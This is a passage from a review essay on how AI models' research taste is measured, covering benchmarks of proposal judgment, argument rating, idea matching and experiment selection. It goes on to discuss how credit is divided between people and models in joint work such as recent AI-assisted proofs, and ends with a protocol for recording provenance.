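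One of their additional experiments does remove part of the framing. In "messy" versions of four tasks, the Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and for the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither fall was statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts never attempted these versions, so we don't know whether people's performance would have fallen as much. The models still had a stated goal and only had to work out how to measure progress toward it.

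The tasks may also require little invention. A model classified 540 of the models' final solutions by how they related to published work, and identified none with an essential part that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had no such part either. Most solutions combined known methods, which was apparently enough to do well.

Problem choice could be tested in a similar way. People and models would each choose problems in the same field, and the same Researcher and Coder would work on all of them. But the results would no longer share a scale. If one project leads to a better way to select training data and another to an explanation of why a model gives wrong answers, chip hours can't show which problem was the better choice. Someone would have to judge which result was more valuable.

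## Judging research ideas and arguments that have no answer key

Suppose one ecologist wants to study whether city noise changes how female birds choose mates, and another whether it changes the songs that young birds learn. No program can determine which project is better, and carrying out both could take years, so evaluators need a substitute for an answer key. They can ask experts which idea they prefer, or check which ideas researchers later pursued. Expert opinions take only weeks to collect, but experts often disagree. Later research shows which ideas people were willing to spend time on, but that can depend on fashion and funding as well as quality.

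### What experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict experts' opinions of AI safety research proposals. AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, including systems that don't exist yet, so its results are often hard to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts that described a research need. One prompt called for research to help a company whose defenses did well in tests but failed against new attacks.

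Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored them alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. They also rated their confidence in their judgment of each set.

Baig and colleagues had two pairs for each prompt, so they could check whether a researcher's preferences matched those of people outside that researcher's discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

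| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and the confidence filter. With discussion alone, agreement was 49%, much as discussion among NeurIPS reviewers did little to increase agreement between separate committees. The 68% figure comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

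For the final test, the researchers kept pairs of proposals that one person had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do on these, they drew a score for each proposal at random from people outside the original discussion and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time. The two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

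Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%, so the top score alone is weak evidence that any model shares the researchers' preferences.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which leaves about four correct answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt, well below chance.

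The researchers and the models received the same instructions to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the prompt, but the models often preferred the proposal that answered the prompt better. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Favoring the more responsive proposal is useful in an assistant but unhelpful when judging whether a project is worth doing.

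### What filtering for agreement removes

The researchers recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and ease of execution differently.

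A filter that raises agreement therefore removes some mistakes, but it also tends to remove the cases on which informed people disagree, which may be the choices that matter most. A funder would particularly like help deciding on a project that half a field thinks is essential and the other half thinks is hopeless. A high score on TASTE would mainly show that a model can recognize which of two proposals most researchers find clearly better.

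The filter used one person's scores and confidence, so it did not remove all disagreement. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside comparisons contradicted the label. The "expert preference" in these labels is also largely that of three researchers, who supplied 79 of them. One of the three supplied 38, and four of the ten researchers supplied none.

Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so misjudging one of them can lower a model's score a lot. Without those pairs, estimated human agreement falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 8.

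The test also contains few outstanding ideas, since only 20 of the researchers' 1,071 scores were a 5. TASTE therefore provides little evidence of whether a model could spot an exceptional proposal. The researchers scored each proposal's question and approach separately, but the labels use only the overall score. Testing models against the two scores could show whether they are worse at judging questions or approaches.

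### Judging arguments

People can often judge an argument even when nobody knows whether its conclusion is true. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* to test models on philosophy, the future of AI and other subjects with little direct evidence. Their index combines three tests.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated highest possible score |
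|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | 100 |

The argument test, LMCA, has 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which describes an earlier version with 951 arguments, lists the qualities that experts rated. These include how central the disputed point is to the text, how successfully the argument attacks it, and how much of the argument is irrelevant. An argument that refutes a minor example would rate high for strength but low for centrality. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'.

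The consistency test, ACCoRD, compares a model's answers from separate conversations. For example, a model that gives a claim a 30% probability should not give a 40% probability to that claim and another both being true. The index uses 567 such human-reviewed checks. Contradictions are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a subject, but consistent answers can also be wrong.

DTBench has 407 questions about decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. They concern unusual cases, such as a model whose choice someone has already predicted or one dealing with a near copy of itself. These questions do have correct answers, and Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

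As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on the argument test. The highest achievable score on the whole index would therefore be about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

Even if Opus 5 had perfect scores on the other two tests, its argument score would have to be at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6, or 56, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. If ratings follow a bell curve, two raters with correlation r put a random pair in the same order with probability

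½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.56 this is about 69%. The same model got 51% on TASTE, where the pairs were supposed to be clear-cut. The gap may be because an argument's text contains much of what a judge needs to assess it, while judging a research proposal requires predicting what will work and what will matter. But the tests also differ in many other ways, including the experts and the instructions.

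LMCA depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. More than half have only one rating. On about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. The researchers report that experts' ratings agreed with one another much more than models' ratings agreed with them. Even so, a high score mostly means that a model's ratings are close to those of one careful expert.

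The dataset paper found that scores aligned well with models' general capabilities, so the index may add little to ordinary exam results. Nobody seems to have calculated its specificity.

The index also measures only how well models judge arguments, and a model that recognizes good arguments may not be able to think of them. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing this second ability, in which one model writes a new argument against a text and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing arguments. They call these ratings "fairly accurate" and hope to add such a measure to the index later. Even then, much of the work of framing a problem would go untested, because the model would still be given a position to attack.

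### What researchers did next

The benchmark *IdeaTaste* compares models' research proposals with 11,566 papers that people later published, between January and August 2026. It covers four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals after being given the ability to search papers published through 2025.

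A language model first summarized each paper or proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a program found the five most similar proposals, and another model judged whether any of them matched it on each part. The paper's score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if a proposal matches the paper on part i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. If a quarter of papers share a problem with another paper, a match on the problem has a weight of 2. If one in 32 shares a research plan, a match on the plan has a weight of 5.

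The models averaged 18% of the human level. The human papers matched one another with scores of only about 11% to 14%, so the models' actual scores averaged roughly 2%, and the 18% is not the share of the papers' ideas that they anticipated. People had an advantage because someone writing in August 2026 could respond to papers and events from earlier that year. The models' scores leveled off well below the human level even when the researchers collected as many proposals as there were papers, so the number of proposals was not the main problem.

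The six models tested were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Most are small or cheap, and none is among the strongest, so the results don't show how the models used in TasteVal, such as Claude Opus 5.5, would do.

*IdeaTaste* concludes that models are better at finding a research community's directions than at reaching its concrete approaches. This goes against the view that framing is models' main weakness. The table averages the published results for two models over the four fields and four kinds of prompt. It shows the share of human papers matched on each part and, in parentheses, that share as a percentage of the human level.

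| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% (26%) | 2.0% (8%) |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% (34%) | 2.7% (7%) |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% (31%) | 0.2% (5%) |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% (23%) | 0.04% (1%) |

Both models matched problems far more often than approaches. People did too, because an approach is more specific and two papers are less likely to share one. Relative to the human level, Llama did no better on problems than on approaches. DeepSeek did somewhat better on problems, but still reached only 8% of the human level on them. The results therefore suggest weaknesses in both problems and approaches, and only DeepSeek's results support the claim that approaches are harder.

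The examples show how a shared problem can lead to different work. Some language models run with parts stored in slower memory, and fetching those parts when needed causes delays. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects these parts so that it would reuse recent ones more often. Given the same field, Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which parts it would need and loading them early. This may be a good idea, but it doesn't count as a match on approach.

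### Does matching reward conformity?

A proposal that nobody pursued gets no credit for matching, even if it is better than everything published. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. The benchmark's creators accept that a high match doesn't imply good research, and they treat matching as a description of what a community chose.

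They also tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other. The table shows how many points lower the proposals scored than the papers on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Quality | Proposals and papers with a match | Proposals and papers without a match |
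|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Expected success | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Overall rating | 10.8 | 11.0 |

The creators conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions. The scores for feasibility and expected success support this, but the overall ratings hardly differ. Expected success is also a doubtful standard, since Si and colleagues found that reviewers' opinions of proposals barely predicted how the projects turned out. The human ideas had also already survived being carried out, while the models' had not.

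The reviewers labeled the document as AI-generated in 86% of reviews of models' proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so some of the gap in ratings could reflect a dislike of machine writing. The review makes it less likely that the models had many excellent ideas despite their low match scores, but a few could easily have gone unnoticed among 48 unmatched proposals.

### Which questions later work answered

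*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* checks whether later papers answered a question, without requiring the question to resemble a published one. Its largest comparison concerned the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. Each method produced 125 questions from papers published by the end of 2020, and GPT-4.1 judged how, if at all, papers from 2021 to 2026 addressed them.

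Two of the methods started from contradictions. A program without a language model looked for pairs of papers that disagreed about the same planet, such as when one detected water in its atmosphere and the other didn't. A fixed template or GPT-4.1 then turned each contradiction into a question.

| Source of the questions | Taken up in some way | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |
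| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Contradictions, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Contradictions, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

GPT-4.1's own questions were the most likely to get some attention, but only 5% of them named a specific object such as a planet. A question about how clouds affect planetary atmospheres will almost certainly get attention, and a single paper is unlikely to settle it.

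The method without a language model had more of its questions answered than GPT-4.1 alone (24.8% compared with 15.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In a second experiment, with about 50 questions from each method at each of four cutoff dates, the method without a language model did better than GPT-4.1 alone for 2020 but worse for 2010, 2015 and 2024. The combination of contradictions and GPT-4.1 did best at all four dates, with 26% to 34% of its questions answered.

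GPT-4.1's training data included papers from after most of the cutoff dates, so memory could have helped it. But its rate of answered questions was about the same at the 2024 cutoff, where the later papers were too recent to be in its training data. People also supplied part of the framing for the contradiction methods by deciding in advance that disagreements between papers make good questions. The experiment suggests that a model can word a good question once something else has found the problem, but GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may not need this help.

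When later papers are used to evaluate research questions, someone must still judge whether a paper answers a question. Two people labeled 90 questions and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.17. Two recent models agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60, but their agreement with either person was 0.21 or lower. Checking only the agreement between the models would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were. GPT-4.1 also labeled 20% of the questions as taken up by later papers when each was paired with evidence meant for a different question.

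The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages, since one judge labeled all the questions. The combined method beat GPT-4.1 alone on answered questions with all three judges tested. Memorization will not be a problem for a set of 200 questions frozen on August 17, 2026, because researchers plan to score them in 2031 against papers from 2027 to 2030.

### Choosing the next direction

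Authors often end a paper by recommending directions for future research. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested whether models would choose those directions too. They made 80 pairs of directions from 19 machine-learning papers. For each pair, a model read a project's goal and results, then chose between a direction the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. It answered twice, with the options in opposite orders.

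The eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. They chose the other direction in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, their choice changed with the order.

Ten people also answered some of the questions and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the models' scores, because each person saw a pair in only one order and the questions covered only 23 pairs. If we count each answer separately, the best model chose the authors' direction about 75% of the time, so it may have matched the authors at least as well as other people did.

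A model could score well on this test without taste. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer to the project description in semantic distance, so always choosing the closer option would score 80%, higher than any model scored. The models evidently did not follow this rule, but a developer could raise a model's score by training it to do so.

A model that disagrees with the authors isn't necessarily wrong, because the direction they recommended may be what they considered most valuable or simply an experiment they had no time for. A statement about future work also doesn't prove that anyone did the work. Still, the models often disagreed in the same way: for 24 of the pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other direction, often one that tested an idea at a larger scale or in more settings. If many laboratories used such models to set their agendas, this shared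 preference could matter more than the average score.

### Picking the best of one's own ideas

When experiments are small, every idea can be tested, including those the model ranked last. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, defined success for each, estimated the chance of achieving it, and ranked the experiments. A separate model then tried to run them all, and three models judged the outcomes.

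This is roughly level 1, since the paper supplies a topic but the model chooses what to test. Of 415 experiments, the judges rated 194 (47%) sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced about two-thirds of all the experiments that did this. Across all models, 66% of the experiments that ran built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

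The models were worse at picking the best of their own proposals. A model's favorite was the experiment that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the first experiment the model wrote down did about as well; the favorite's advantage was 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The favorite was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

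One reason is that the models started with obvious ideas. The first experiment they wrote appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, and the fifth did 35% of the time. The models then tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them. For one paper whose appendix argued that its method was correct, the four larger models began all eight of their lists with the same check of that argument.

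Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of success and oᵢ is 1 if the experiment succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the success rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the planned experiments, did about as well. The extra reading and searching that went into designing the experiments did not measurably improve the forecasts.

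These results depend on models as judges, which can be biased. The judges had access to the experiments' results and tended to favor experiments that were obvious or had succeeded. They may have undervalued a bold choice that failed for an interesting reason. The models being tested were told that every experiment would be run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. No people took the test, and researchers might also struggle to pick the best of their own five ideas.

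Choosing well among research ideas matters more when testing them takes more money or time. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 on average when one model worked alone, so a laboratory could run them all. When an experiment takes months, a model that has good ideas but can't tell which is best still needs someone else to choose.

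## Working out who contributed what in joint human-AI work

When a person chooses which of a model's ideas to pursue, the result is joint work, even if the model wrote every word. People can disagree sharply about how to divide the credit. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede recount the heated dispute that followed over what mathematicians and AI had each contributed. A project is evidence that a model can frame problems only if the framing came from the model, so evaluators need the work's provenance, a record of which person or system introduced each part.

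### How framing passes between people and models

A person can shape a model's work in at least five ways. The examples come from an imaginary project on city noise and birdsong.

| Route | Example | What the person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Find out whether individual birds adjust their song." | The question |
| Follow-up correction | "That compares different birds. Could the low-voiced ones have left?" | A rival explanation |
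| Choice among outputs | Keeping one of 20 proposed questions | A judgment of what is worth asking |
| Editing | Changing "louder" to "higher-pitched" | The terms |
| Stopping | Ending the session once a question looks testable | Part of the standard for an answer |

Some mathematicians now state in their papers what they and the AI each contributed. For *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), AI systems explored proof routes and looked for counterexamples, while the author supplied the problem, the source papers, the target and the strategic direction, and decided which routes to keep. For *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude generated the mathematical ideas and the proofs, but the author chose which problems to attack and when to abandon them. Dropping the problems on which a model gets stuck makes it look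 more successful than it is.

Follow-up corrections are easy to overlook. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says AI solved the problem autonomously. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic. Forum participants then settled which version of the problem was the real one, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. Aristotle used the reply to produce a formal proof on January 6. The AI systems may have found the proof autonomously, but people had decided what needed proving.

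A model's framing can also be mistaken for the user's. If a user asks how noise affects birdsong, the model may take "song" to mean pitch, and the user may never notice that it made a choice. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the systems rarely track who shaped the user's request. They point out that a system can shape a request without taking the initiative, by silently filling in a default, or take the initiative without shaping the request, by asking a clarifying question.

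Users may also adopt a model's rewording, or ask for something that the model suggested earlier. Some have a reason not to disclose the model's help. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if mathematicians discount theorems proved with AI but can't detect undisclosed help, they will penalize only those who are open about using AI.

### The best of 20 outputs

Choosing among outputs can make an average generator look exceptional. Suppose the quality of a model's research questions follows a bell curve. If a person reads n of them and picks the best, the pick will on average exceed the model's mean by this many standard deviations:

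E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at quality x and Φ(x) is the share of outputs worse than x. The formula averages over every possible quality of the best output, weighted by the chance that one output has that quality and the other n − 1 are worse. For 20 outputs, the answer is about 1.87.

Nobody picks perfectly, so the real gain is smaller. If the person's impressions correlate with true quality at r, the gain is r × E(n).

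| Outputs to choose from | Gain with perfect judgment | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Suppose a model and an ecologist are equally good at asking questions, and someone compares the best of the model's 20 questions with a single question from the ecologist. The model will win 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 questions is equally likely to be the best.

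The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. If the model's 20 outputs contain only three different questions, the gain from perfect judgment falls to about 0.85. If the person corrects the model between attempts, the corrections may also improve later outputs, so the formula no longer isolates the effect of choosing.

To correct for selection, readers need to know how many outputs the model produced (including in abandoned sessions), how much they differed, who chose among them, and whether the chooser had already seen any results. The best check is to have new judges score both the chosen output and a random sample of the rest. The chooser's own scores would exaggerate the gain because of regression to the mean.

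Whoever chooses among the options should get credit for the gain from choosing. Models can't yet reliably produce that gain themselves. Kanke found that the experiment a model picked from its own five was hardly better than the first one it wrote.

### What people remember

The simplest way to find out who had an idea is to ask the people involved. *The AI Memory Gap* tested how well this works with 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They wrote each idea as one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about it. They had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and when it was available they had to paste in its text rather than type their own.

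About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had not written. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Random guessing would be right half the time on each question.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
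|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

People did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was when they had written up an idea from the chatbot. They nearly always recognized these sentences, so their mistake was to claim the idea as their own. This case matters most for framing, because a researcher who develops a model's question in their own words will probably misremember the question as theirs.

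For these sentences, people were slightly more confident when they were wrong about the idea's source. Across the whole test, they overestimated their own accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The study's design may exaggerate how much this problem affects research. Participants had 40 tiny ideas in one session and saw only the sentences afterward, so their own wording was a misleading clue to an idea's source. A scientist would probably remember better where the central idea of a two-year project came from. But such a project also involves far more conversations with models, and many contribution statements are written from memory. The description of the work in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, for example, is the author's reconstruction.

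### Whether a log settles the matter

A recorded history doesn't depend on memory, but people still have to interpret it. Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, had 20 people at a large software company edit two images with AI. For one image, participants decided what to change and the AI made the changes. For the other, a tool called Roop also suggested edits, which they could accept, reject or redirect. Fourteen of the 20 rated their own creative role lower when the AI made suggestions, and the median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale.

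Participants then marked which parts of the second image were mainly their own work, mainly the AI's, or shared. They did this before seeing Roop's history, which was displayed as a heat map over the image. The program had counted each region's chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and accepted edits, then ranked the regions. Edits that a participant had started with a brush automatically got the top score.

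Six participants reconsidered something after seeing the history of their work with the AI. One had credited the AI with some buildings but decided the work was shared after seeing requests they had forgotten making. Another was reminded of a request about a road but still credited the AI, because they had given up and accepted a result they didn't want. A third saw similar back-and-forth as proof of their own creative work. The number of messages therefore can't measure a person's contribution.

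Eleven participants distinguished between asking for something and deciding how it looked. "I wanted zombies," one explained. "I didn't know what specific kind of zombies." A more precise map would not have resolved this, because both decisions went into the same zombie. Ideas also carried over between edits. After the AI generated a yellow dress, one participant asked for yellow boots. They said the dress had inspired the boots but considered the boots their own decision. A log would show the order of these events, but not whether one led to the other.

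The researchers introduced the heat map in terms of human and AI creative effort, which may have encouraged people to dispute its scores. The study also had only 20 participants, who each spent about 15 minutes per image. Its main lesson for evaluators is to record what happened separately from how people interpreted it.

### When the model takes the lead

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how the style of collaboration affects the ideas people produce. They asked 486 people for creative new uses of car features such as cameras and sensors, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group worked without AI, and GPT-4.1 took a different role in each of the other four. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The researchers measured diversity as each idea's semantic distance from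 the average of the other ideas in its group.

| Role of GPT-4.1 | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Rewrote the person's idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| Chatted freely | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |

Only the groups in which the model rewrote ideas or asked questions produced significantly better ideas than the group working alone. Rewriting made ideas more alike, while questions made them more varied than people's first attempts. In 20 conversations the researchers examined from the rewriting group, 90% of participants accepted the model's version without developing it further.

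Maier and colleagues then had 640 people invent a product for British students costing less than £40. Rewriting and questions both raised quality again. Questions also led to more variety and a stronger feeling of ownership than a single rewrite did. This time, suggestions also preserved variety well, and questions had no significant advantage in variety over a new multi-step version of rewriting. The loss of variety therefore depends on how the rewriting is done.

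The researchers recommend questions to keep people in the creative lead, but the condition in which the model asked questions also gave people facts and analogies. One participant had proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a security system after the model pointed out that the cameras could see in the dark. A strong feeling of ownership doesn't show that the framing came from the person, since a well-placed fact can redirect an idea without the person feeling they have lost control of it.

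### Whether the finished text gives it away

An evaluator might hope to identify the model's contribution from the finished work. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and some without. Each team submitted a first version and a revision a week later. The questions were set in advance, so the study is about level 2 and can't show who would have found a better question.

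Human reviewers rated proposals written with and without AI almost equally, with the AI-assisted ones 0.04 points ahead on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.31 to 0.40). Revision raised scores by 0.18 points. As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher across six ratings, while the human averages were identical. Someone relying on GPT-4.1 would have credited AI with an improvement that people didn't see, though the evidence that its ratings differed from theirs is borderline (p = 0.059). Teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions could have hidden or created an effect.

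The researchers also tested whether a program could tell from a team's question and proposed method whether the team had used AI. The best classifiers were right about 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. This is far too unreliable for deciding who contributed what to a particular proposal.

### A scheme that separates origin from checking

The finished text shows little about who contributed what, so authors need to report how they worked. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose a reporting scheme for information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data. The scheme describes each stage of a project separately.

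| Stage | Possible descriptions |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | A person posed it; AI refined it; AI originated it |
| Finding the solution | Direct prompting; back-and-forth collaboration; automated search or agents |
| Checking the reasoning | No complete check; the authors; an independent expert; a proof-checking program |
| Checking computations | None needed; ordinary numerical evidence; a rigorous certificate; a certificate that others reproduced or a program formally checked |
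| Explaining the result | AI led; authors revised an AI draft; people led |

A central rule is to treat who produced an argument and whether it has been checked as separate questions. If a model supplies a lemma (an intermediate result used in a proof) and the authors check it, the lemma still came from the model. A person's proof isn't fully verified if it relies on a model's lemma that nobody has checked.

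Separate labels also expose weak points. In one project, AI agents developed a proof about how much information can get through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Rigorous certificates support the proof's computations, but the author publicly admitted that they didn't fully understand it. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer that nobody has fully checked the reasoning that connects the computations to the theorem.

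They advise against assigning percentages of credit, because measuring it by time spent, text written or importance would give different answers. For example, a short lemma may make a whole proof possible.

People formulated the problem in all 24 of the classified results. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because many of the results settle known conjectures, which people had already posed. Authors may also be reluctant to disclose that a model thought of the question. Still, because people formulated these problems, the number AI has solved, however large, doesn't measure its ability to find problems.

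The formulation label can also miss part of the framing. In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), Knuth describes an open problem that he came across while writing a book and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. The problem is to divide all the one-way links of a three-dimensional grid into three closed routes, each visiting every point once. Knuth had solved the smallest case discussed, and a friend had found solutions for grids up to 16 points wide, so there was good reason to expect a general answer. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026) credits Claude with restating the problem several times in mathematically significant ways. The question was Knuth's, so it would be labelled human-formulated, even though some of the terms that led to the answer came from the model.

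### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on November 20, 2026, shows what the scheme can and can't settle. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude.

The problem clearly came from humans. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and Alpöge had been drawn to it since student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

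MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge recalls starting in a simpler mathematical setting, then steering the search toward another where two ideas might be combined. The choice of setting was therefore at least partly Alpöge's. To divide the credit further, we would need to know who first proposed each idea and who saw that they might combine.

Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The solution stage is therefore best described as a back-and-forth collaboration in which the model's share grew.

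The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and two Lean organizations endorsed it the next day. This meets the scheme's highest level for checking the reasoning, but it doesn't show who thought of the steps. There is hardly any explanation for human readers. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that an attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Without a readable proof, other mathematicians can't easily judge which lemma was key, so this part of the attribution depends on Alpöge's opinion.

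Alpöge's account could understate Claude's share, because people tend to claim a model's ideas as their own after developing them. It could also overstate that share, because Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude.

Credit for smaller results can be easier to divide. Tian worked with GPT-6 Astra on codes that spread data over several machines so that a failed one can be rebuilt. The model proposed an argument based on shortened codes, and further prompting led to another based on submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. Tian checked the reasoning and revised the model's draft. But "further prompting" could mean anything from "try again" to a detailed hint, and readers would need the text of the prompts to tell which.

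### A minimal protocol

An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning ahead. For a project on city noise and birdsong, a minimal protocol would have four parts.

1. **Write down the framing before using a model.** The researcher records the question, its terms and what would count as an answer, dates the note, and lists any earlier conversations with a model about the subject. If the note is about pitch and the final paper is about how females respond to song, the change happened during the project.
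2. **Keep full logs.** These should include system instructions, retrieved papers, corrections and abandoned sessions. They can show whether the researcher or the model first mentioned females. The researcher should also note ideas that came up away from the computer, as they occur.
3. **Keep all outputs.** The record should show how many questions the model proposed and which one the researcher chose, so that others can measure the effect of selection.
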